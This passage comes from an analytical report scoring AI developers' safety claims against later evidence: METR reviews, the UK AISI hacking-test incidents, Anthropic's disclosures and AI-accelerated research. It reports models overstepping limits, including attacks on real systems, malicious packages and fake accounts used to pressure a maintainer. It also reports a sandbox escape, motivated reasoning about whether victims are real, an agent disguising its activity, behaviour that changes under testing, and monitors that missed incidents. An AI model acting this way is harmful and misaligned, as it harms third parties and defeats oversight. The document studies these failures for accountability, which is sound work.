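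Anthropic changed its report during that process. An earlier draft of the review raised 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version raised nine minor and three significant ones. METR found Anthropic's redactions small and reasonable. But it couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to a checklist of assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on, so readers have to trust that METR interpreted those answers correctly.

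METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 report in March and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It mainly doubted the pre-release alignment tests, in which staff and software look for bad behaviour, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. METR also noted some mild misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It wrote that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been on sale for weeks without a major incident.

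That reassurance was weaker than it seemed, because an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into real organisations' systems during a hacking test in January 2026, and Anthropic did not discover this until August.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published the third review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. They call it "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented but changed none of its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

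A veto weakens a review even if the company never uses it, because the public would not see a review the company had blocked. The terms have since improved. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) states that, for a November review of the same report's section on AI research, Anthropic could redact only non-public information and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything.

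### The UK institute's test

On 28 July 2026, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving a system on which they were testing models' hacking skills. The models had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off the filters that normally block hacking, so that it could test the full extent of their skills.

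UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, a model took action against real people or organisations, and the institute counted 19 such actions. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no real-world harm, but it wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people being vigilant. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents, and later agents reused its accounts. The nine runs were therefore not independent, so 9 out of 43 may be a poor estimate of how often Mythos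 5 would misbehave this way.

A faulty test partly explains the rule-breaking. In a number of runs, the instructions wrongly led the model to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But the institute found that Mythos 5 broke the rules in some runs even when it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", which suggested that it thought they were part of the exercise. To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the attack in a simulation with no internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). They stopped the model just before it submitted the code and edited its summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer or the internet was real. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm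 a real person and was outside the rules. It still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the team also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples.

So an honest mistake about the setting can't be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues favour motivated reasoning as an explanation, meaning that the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue. They identified 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave about the maintainer, all pointing towards the maintainer being simulated. Mythos 5 used these arguments more than any other model tested.

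The problem extended beyond Mythos 5. Six of the seven models with usable results often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would hurt real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but it showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test. A simulation can't show whether the model would be as careful in real situations.

### Anthropic's own incidents

Anthropic had found similar behaviour in its own tests. On 30 July, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a contractor's faulty set-up had left them connected.

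In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key that one of them leaked to enter a real security company's database. In another case, Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped after identifying them as real.

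In July, Anthropic described these cases as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. According to a critic quoted by Mowshowitz, a letter it sent to Congress called them "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". The company later retreated from the letter. On 9 September, Anthropic (2026) withdrew the July interpretation. It now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that Claude was reckless in pursuing its task. It admitted that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

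In its September account, Anthropic also disclosed the January incident with the early Opus 4.6. It had missed the incident in July because its first search left out a set of transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

Anthropic argued that its models had only been trying to solve the exercises, had not coordinated with one another and had not concealed evidence. This holds for its own four incidents, the only ones the September account covers, but less well for the UK test, where one agent offered to collaborate with others and edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it.

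### The police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, lists cases in which Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Some involved sites run by federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic said the known cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the incidents from the summer.

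Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes the best-known case. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was assigned to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved homicide and filled in the police form, claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

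The police system marked the tip as spam, and no one investigated it. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### What Anthropic knew in August

The August risk report came out on 14 August but covered the period up to 15 July. By then Anthropic had published its first three incidents and the UK institute had published its own. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised the rating. The report therefore took some of the bad news into account, so critics can't say that Anthropic ignored the July incidents when it chose "low".

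When Anthropic chose "low", it knew that its models had attacked real systems, but it did not yet understand how far they would go when the evidence pointed to real victims. It had not finished the analysis that made it withdraw its July explanation, and it had not disclosed the January incident. It also didn't know about the police tip that Claude had sent four weeks before the report came out. The detailed UK replays came later, in October.

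### Which parts of the argument failed

The incidents are consistent with a low probability of catastrophe, but a year without a catastrophe does little to confirm it. The incidents are better evidence about three premises.

Anthropic's first claim is that it understood its models' known misbehaviour. It maintains that recklessness and biased reasoning were familiar problems that it had described in milder forms. Claude Fable 5, for example, had justified taking part in price-fixing in a business test after calling the practice unethical. But Anthropic also wrote that the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences of these problems can be, so its earlier view was too optimistic. If the behaviour instead counts as a new, context-dependent problem, it falls under Anthropic's fourth claim, that such problems are unlikely to do much harm. The harm was small, although in the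 worst UK case this was because a volunteer was suspicious.

The second premise is that pre-release tests are realistic enough to find serious problems. Anthropic concedes that its auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. When it built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%.

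A clean test result is more reassuring when the test is better at catching problems. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a severe problem. If the tests would catch it nine times out of ten and they find nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. If they would catch it only half the time, the chance falls to about 5%. The incidents suggest that Anthropic's tests were closer to the second case for this type of behaviour, as METR had suspected in March. They are weaker evidence about whether the tests would catch a model with consistently bad goals, because none of the models showed any goal beyond its task.

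The third premise is that people would notice trouble quickly. The UK institute was alerted three days after the first misbehaviour, and then contained the incident within about an hour. Anthropic took roughly two months to notice the police tip and seven months to notice the January break-in. Its monitoring had concentrated on staff use of coding agents. On 31 August it wrote that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by outside companies, where it mostly checked a sample of transcripts afterwards. The biological filters had failed similarly, on contractor traffic that nobody was monitoring.

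Anthropic's main defence is that its commercial safeguards would have stopped the worst of this. It tested the filters on Fable 5 and found that they would have blocked its three main incidents. That is reassuring for customers, but Anthropic itself argues that a catastrophe is more likely to start with models its staff use internally, and it was still expanding its monitoring of those models in August. New monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, but another set, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

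### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's thresholds measure what a model can do rather than how likely it is to misbehave, so there are fewer claims to check. OpenAI's boldest claim about conduct is that GPT-6 Astra was the most aligned model in the world. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't test this in their replays because Astra recognised the simulation so often that they excluded its results.

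OpenAI's record in practice has been mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in far fewer of the UK runs than Mythos 5 did, but both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 often attacked in the replays. OpenAI also disclosed in July that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through an unknown software flaw and hacked Hugging Face. In one respect the escape was worse than Anthropic's incidents, because Anthropic's models had an open internet connection and didn't need to break out. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search in which Anthropic found its first three cases.

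Google DeepMind's critical levels also describe abilities. None of these incidents involved a Google model, but the UK replays didn't include one. Without a comparable test, the lack of reported incidents doesn't show that Google's models are better behaved.

| Claim | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2025 to August 2026: catastrophe from misalignment is unlikely | No catastrophe, which a much higher risk would also predict | Cannot be scored |
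| Anthropic, April 2026: its standard of rigor would not do for more capable models | Mythos 5 attacked real targets within four months | Borne out |
| Anthropic, to July 2026: known recklessness and biased reasoning are mild | Break-ins, malicious code and fake accounts | Optimistic error, by Anthropic's own revision |
| Anthropic, July 2026: its incidents were closer to operational failures | Withdrawn in September | Optimistic error |
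| Anthropic, October 2026: the unintended actions had minimal impact | No known harm | Borne out so far |
| OpenAI, September 2026: GPT-6 Astra is the most aligned model | Recognised the UK simulation too often to give a usable result | Cannot be scored |

The February rating for Opus 4.6 is the hardest to judge. The January break-in happened before Anthropic published the rating, and knowing about it would surely have changed what the company wrote. But the break-in involved an early version of the model, in a test without safeguards, and Anthropic has not yet studied it as closely as the other three incidents. METR's investigation may make this clearer. In September Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and to let employees share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, and both sides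 can extend it.

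## Did developers recognise when AI began to speed up their own research?

METR staff also worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 to study how much Claude was speeding up the research that produces the next Claude. Constantin reported that, by August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's production software. Anthropic had published its own assessments of the risk in February and August, and METR could compare the August one with a longer private version. Outsiders can rarely check a developer's claims this way.

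### Why faster research counts as a risk

Faster research harms nobody directly, but Anthropic treats it as a danger because, if AI improves very quickly, every other danger arrives sooner and the defences may not be ready. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that AI systems might by then be doing much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments, so a model with bad goals could tamper with the evidence.

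Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes how the speed-up could also reinforce itself. Better models do more research work, which adds to total research effort, which produces better models. If this loop is strong enough, progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed number of chips. Davidson thinks this has become more likely but is far from inevitable, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit how much the extra work achieves.

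Anthropic's threshold is met if its models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration", which matters more here. Dramatic acceleration requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" its models' overall capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be twice the fastest it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

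Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling each researcher's output. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that rate means making two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only triples, methods have to become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years.

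In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, extends this reasoning to people. She assumes that discoveries depend equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, so output grows with the square root of each. Tripling output with the same computing power would then take nine times as much labour. She estimates the necessary increase at four to nine times at first and perhaps ten times by now, because a faster pace also uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

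Anthropic revised its policy four times between the February and July versions, and rewrote this threshold during those revisions. The wording above comes from the July version, which was in force when Anthropic made its August claim. In February, the company's case rested on the narrower question of whether its best model could do its researchers' jobs.

### The February survey

Anthropic's February report put the risk of catastrophe from automated research at "very low", because Claude Opus 4.6 was "not at (or very close to)" being able to automate the work fully. The company's own tests could no longer show this, since the model did too well on most of them. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none of them believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

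METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report, but its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) argues that the survey could not establish it. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would all have chosen it, and Anthropic could have reported the same result. METR suggested adding an option below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

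Five of the 16 had not chosen the lowest answer at first. Anthropic messaged them directly and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had come to think less of the model on reflection. One of the five never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted this missing answer as a "no". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one did not say.

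METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. If one of the other eleven had misread the question and underrated the model, the follow-ups would not have caught the mistake, so they could only make the result more reassuring.

Employees who weren't sure how to answer would also have known from the survey's framing which answer the company expected. The company told them at the start that the survey was a main input for ruling the next safety level in or out. The crucial question was in a table of capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

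METR also thought Anthropic had asked too narrow a question. Progress could be far faster without any researcher being fully replaced, if AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

A larger and better-worded survey would still have had a problem, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it and felt like 80, so the programmers overrated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

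AI tools have improved a great deal since then. METR's later experiments suggested that AI probably did make developers faster by early 2026, but METR struggled to measure by how much, partly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

Anthropic's staff gave higher figures. According to *wunan's shortform*, a discussion thread, the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gave heavy users' own estimates of how much the model increased their output, with a median of 2 times and a mean of more than 3 times. Commenters doubted these estimates, and one cited METR's trial. If Anthropic's staff overestimated their gains as much as METR's programmers had, the median would fall to about 1.3 times. An outsider's essay, *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), put the speed-up for research engineers at 1.4 times at the start of 2026, rising to about 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic by the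 spring. These figures roughly match the corrected median, but that may be luck, since the correction comes from different people using older tools.

The question is hard to answer partly because "how much faster" has more than one meaning. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and asked both how much more value they created with AI and how long the same tasks would have taken without it. A researcher may use AI to build an interactive data display in an hour and count several days saved, even though they would never have spent that long on it without AI. This saves time in one sense, but adds little to the research.

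Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions but requires other assumptions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argued that this meant each researcher's effective output had more than doubled. Kwa (2026) assumes that code is as good and as concise as it used to be, but if AI writes three lines where a person would have written one, much of the increase is just longer code. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

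By November, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a speed-up of about 12 times from the company's internal models. Cotra notes that this is close to the tenfold increase in labour she had calculated. The agreement deserves some weight because she worked from the models' overall progress rather than from staff impressions. But her result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally, and she calls it very uncertain.

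The programmers in METR's trial overestimated how much AI helped them. The same tendency probably made the February survey's results too alarming, while the survey's framing and follow-ups probably made them too reassuring. With 16 people surveyed, it is impossible to tell how these effects balanced out.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic relied less on impressions in August. It rated the risk from automated research "low" but, according to ai.rud.is, with noticeably less conviction than in February, partly because its best tests no longer registered improvement. It said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

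*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the longer, unpublished one, which was less definite. In private, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public version left out how close the estimate was to 2 and the possibility that the company had already passed it.

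Using one of the leading indicators in the private report, METR calculated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two". In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July, the report's cut-off date, was low. But METR thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

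METR did not conclude that Anthropic had crossed the line. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. An estimate of 1.97 is too close to 2 to settle the question. If the uncertainty was as wide as METR later gave for its own main estimate (1.5 to 2.8), and the true figure was equally likely to be above or below 1.97, the chance that it exceeded 2 would be about 46%. Anthropic's view that the estimate was probably too high would lower this, but a reader of "not yet" would hardly have guessed that the odds were anywhere near even.

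The cause of the speed-up was also uncertain. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had driven the faster progress of 2025, but it believed its models had become a key factor by the following July. Under its threshold, a doubling counts only if AI plausibly contributed a lot to it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's second November document covers a later period and uses more evidence. METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the work from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic paid METR nothing but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. METR neither requested nor received access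 to Anthropic's unreleased models.

METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many test results into one score.

| What METR estimated | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
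|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offered two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the recent improvement look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to these tests than its rivals do. METR also warned that the speed-up might apply only to tasks that a computer can grade, not to the messier work that makes up much of research.

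Unreleased models contributed a good deal to the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that once they are included, one can no longer argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise went on at its old pace, as one could with only the models Anthropic had sold. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop that Davidson describes.) Anthropic's published estimates had also been rising, from at least 1.5 times in a September system card to about 1.7 in another.

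METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this guess substantially uncertain and thought other factors probably contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. The redactions covered METR's analysis of several possible bottlenecks and limited how precisely METR could report its estimates.

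*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports some disagreement and uncertainty within METR's team, and METR attributed the main conclusion to most of the staff who worked on it. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra went further than the team, arguing from METR's published report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

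Whether Anthropic had crossed the policy's line in October depends partly on what "twice as fast" is compared with. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one. Anthropic is then moving about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI, and it would have to reach 2.4 times the old pace to be moving twice as fast. On this reading of the policy, it had not crossed the line in October. Someone who compares today's pace only with the old sustained rate, as Cotra does, would conclude that it had.

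### Anthropic's change of position in November

Anthropic was preparing to go public that autumn, so it had to describe its risks in regulatory filings. Zinner compared three versions of the same passage.

In the filing of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently meet" its threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this decision on how fast it was progressing overall and on the abilities it expected future models to have, not on the behaviour of its current models. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any of them as exceeding the threshold.

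One day before the last filing, Anthropic stated in a system card that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, because the card covers one model and the filing covers where the company's research is heading. But readers can't easily tell from the two documents whether anything had changed between them.

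Using an expectation is sensible here because, as Anthropic noted in the filing, much of the evidence comes from lagging indicators. Test scores measure finished models, so by the time they show faster progress, the research behind those models is months old, and a company that waited for clear scores would always give its warning late.

However, outsiders can't check Anthropic's expectation. Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind or say how large the acceleration would be or when it would happen, and it redacted evidence from METR's report, including its forecasts for future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company wrote that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

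Under the policy, Anthropic plans to record and monitor all critical AI development work, run ambitious security projects, and test its models' alignment more systematically. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

### Wrong, rounded or late?

Nobody has shown that the claim "not yet by a factor of 2" was wrong. Anthropic's best estimate in August was below 2, METR calculated a figure below 2 from the same data, and most of the researchers who saw the evidence thought the company had not crossed that threshold. The claim would count as an optimistic error only if better evidence showed that the July models had crossed it.

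The rounding is easier to criticise. Both 1.2 and 1.97 are less than 2, but they call for very different levels of concern, and Anthropic knew its estimate was close to the top of that range. Keeping secrets from competitors doesn't explain the choice, since "roughly two" would have revealed hardly any more than "less than two". The public version gave readers a more comforting picture than the company had.

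The public also learned late that Anthropic had privately thought a doubling plausible. METR disclosed this on 5 November, twelve weeks after the August report. "Not yet" described only the pace at the time, but the threshold includes the word "expect", and a company that already estimates nearly a doubling has reason to expect one soon. In an essay on 12 September, Amodei wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors could outrun people's ability to control it, and he called for a slower pace. But he was writing about the whole industry and did not give the missing figure.

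Anthropic made a clearer mistake in the October filing. It said it might be late to discover that AI was speeding up its research, and a week later conceded that this had already happened.

In Anthropic's defence, the uncertainty is wide enough that a cautious analyst could defend almost any figure from 1.3 to 3. METR examined the private evidence and still judged the risk from the July models to be low. Outsiders had mostly expected less acceleration than Anthropic reported. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic also invited METR in, gave it what METR called unprecedented access, and let it publish its criticism of the August wording. METR could make its comparison only because Anthropic had written down its doubts and shown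 them to an outsider. No other developer has opened its records on this question so far, so nobody can say whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind noticed any sooner.

| Claim by Anthropic | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026: Opus 4.6 is not close to automating AI research | METR's tests; months on sale with no credible report of it | Borne out, though the survey didn't establish it |
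| February 2026: the risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | No catastrophe, which a higher risk would also predict | Cannot be scored |
| August 2026: AI speeds up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | Private estimate just below 2; METR's figure of 1.97 | Cannot be scored, but worded too reassuringly |
| 26 October 2026: it may miss an acceleration until afterwards | Admitted on 2 November that this had already happened | Optimistic error, by Anthropic's own revision |
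| 10 November 2026: threshold met on expected progress | None yet | Cannot yet be scored |

The November determination may become testable when Anthropic publishes the data on acceleration it promised in the Mythos 5.2 system card. Even then, a slower pace wouldn't necessarily show that the company was wrong, because Amodei has been asking the industry to slow down, and if it does, the doubling Anthropic expected might not happen.

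## Do the errors lean towards optimism, towards pessimism, or neither way?

The errors lean towards optimism, but there are too few to rule out chance. Of the 23 claims in the table below, 11 held up and 12 were wrong in whole or in part. Nine of the 12 errors made a danger look smaller than it was, and the other three made it look larger. The table leaves out another dozen or so claims that have no verdict, including Anthropic's assurances that misaligned models or automated research are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The last column gives a rough judgement of how hard it would be for new evidence to overturn each verdict.

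| Claim | Date | Kind | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: people could misuse GPT-2 for fake news, abuse and spam | Feb 2019 | Harm forecast | Pessimistic error | Medium |
| OpenAI: GPT-3 could help with spam, fraud and misinformation | 2020 | Harm forecast | Borne out | High |
| OpenAI: amateurs with GPT-3 pose no immediate threat | 2020 | Harm forecast | Optimistic error | Low |
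| OpenAI and others: models will be useful to propagandists | Jan 2023 | Harm forecast | Borne out | High |
| Microsoft: Bing's chatbot has safeguards against harmful content | Feb 2023 | Safety claim | Optimistic error | High |
| OpenAI: GPT-4 is no better than existing hacking tools | Mar 2023 | Safety claim | Optimistic error | Medium |
| Altman: AI persuasion is a grave concern for the 2024 election | May 2023 | Harm forecast | Pessimistic error | Medium |
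| Amodei: AI may supply the missing steps to biological weapons in two to three years | July 2023 | Harm forecast | Pessimistic error at two years | Low |
| OpenAI: emotional reliance on GPT-4o needs study | Aug 2024 | Harm forecast | Borne out | Medium |
| OpenAI: o3 and o4-mini do not reach High for biology | Apr 2025 | Threshold claim | Borne out | Low |
| OpenAI: the GPT-4o update is ready | Apr 2025 | Safety claim | Optimistic error | High |
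| xAI: staff will monitor Grok around the clock | May 2025 | Safety claim | Optimistic error | High |
| Anthropic: cannot rule out that Opus 4 needs stronger protections | May 2025 | Threshold claim | Borne out | Low |
| OpenAI: any new model could reach High for hacking | Dec 2025 | Harm forecast | Borne out | Medium |
| Anthropic: very low risk from known biological and chemical weapons | Feb 2026 | Safety claim | Optimistic error | High |
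| Anthropic: Opus 4.6 is not close to automating AI research | Feb 2026 | Threshold claim | Borne out | Medium |
| Anthropic: Mythos Preview is exceptionally good at hacking, and rivals will soon match it | Apr 2026 | Harm forecast | Borne out | High |
| Anthropic: its standard of rigor would not do for stronger models | Apr 2026 | Harm forecast | Borne out | Medium |
| Anthropic: its models' recklessness is mild | To July 2026 | Safety claim | Optimistic error | High |
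| Anthropic: its models' break-ins were closer to operational failures | July 2026 | Safety claim | Optimistic error | High |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and others: more cyberattacks within months | Aug 2026 | Harm forecast | Borne out | Medium |
| Anthropic: its models' unintended actions had minimal impact | Oct 2026 | Safety claim | Borne out so far | Medium |
| Anthropic: it may miss a speed-up in its research until afterwards | Oct 2026 | Harm forecast | Optimistic error | High |

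Some of the counting is a matter of choice. The misuses in OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement count as one claim because they came in one document. OpenAI's underestimate of GPT-3 spam counts together with its view of amateurs because both verdicts rest on the same 2022 review. A partly correct claim counts as an error, which makes developers look slightly worse than they were. For example, Amodei was right that models would soon know the biology, and OpenAI was right that GPT-4 was poor at finding new flaws, but both were wrong in other respects.

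### How much twelve errors can prove

A sign test gives the probability of a split this uneven if each error were equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With n errors, of which m go in the less common direction, the two-sided probability is

p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,m)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k errors out of n. If seven of nine errors went in one direction, p would be 2 × (1 + 9 + 36) / 512, or 0.18. A split that uneven would arise by chance almost one time in five, though many people would call it a clear pattern. For the table's nine out of 12, p is 0.15. Researchers usually want p below 0.05 before they treat a result as more than chance.

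A sample of 12 errors is too small to show that developers are unbiased. If their errors were optimistic three times in four, a sample that size would give a p-value below 0.05 only about 39% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a bias that strong would require about 30 errors.

The result also changes when disputed verdicts change.

| Change to the count | Optimistic to pessimistic | p |
|---|---|---|
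| None | 9 to 3 | 0.15 |
| Count Anthropic's two errors about the same incidents as one | 8 to 3 | 0.23 |
| Count GPT-2's fake news, abuse and spam separately | 9 to 5 | 0.42 |
| Score Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" as an optimistic error | 10 to 3 | 0.09 |
| Do that, and leave Amodei's forecast unscored | 10 to 2 | 0.04 |
| Keep only the errors with high confidence | 7 to 0 | 0.02 |

Some verdicts would probably change if someone else scored the cases. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), two people judged whether passages from companies' risk disclosures described a later incident specifically, generally or not at all, and they agreed 88% of the time. At that rate, a second scorer would disagree with about three of the 23 verdicts above, and changing two is enough to lower p from 0.15 to 0.04.

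The strongest apparent evidence of optimism is in the last row of the table, where all six errors in claims made since the start of 2024 are optimistic. That may be because optimistic errors are easier and quicker to establish. An optimistic error usually leads to a visible event, such as Grok praising Hitler, and the company often admits it. Establishing a pessimistic error means showing that a harm did not happen, which takes longer and is harder to do with confidence. OpenAI's error about the GPT-4o update was clear within days, while Amodei's forecast could not be proved wrong until its deadline.

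Hidden misuse works the other way, by making safety claims look right, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

The test also treats the errors as independent, but four of the nine optimistic errors are Anthropic's, and in all four Anthropic revised its own earlier view. A table like this one overrepresents companies that publish a lot and correct themselves.

### Does the direction depend on the kind of claim?

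Developers may be too pessimistic about future models, predicting that harm will come sooner or be more severe than it turns out to be, but too reassuring about their current models.

| Kind of claim | Borne out | Optimistic error | Pessimistic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm forecast | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Safety claim | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Threshold claim | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The safety claims fit this idea well. The harm forecasts fit it only loosely, because most of them came true and two of the five wrong ones understated the risk. OpenAI underestimated amateurs in 2020, and Anthropic warned in October 2026 that it might miss an acceleration it had already missed. The threshold claims don't fit at all, since none of the three was wrong, though Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" came closest. Threshold claims are also hard to prove wrong, because a company that treats a model as over the line "without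 definitive evidence" has said almost nothing that a later test could refute.

Five of the 12 errors are harm forecasts, including all three pessimistic errors. If the pessimistic errors were spread at random among the 12, the chance that all three would be harm forecasts is 10 in 220, or 4.5%. If Amodei's forecast is not scored, the equivalent chance is 11%.

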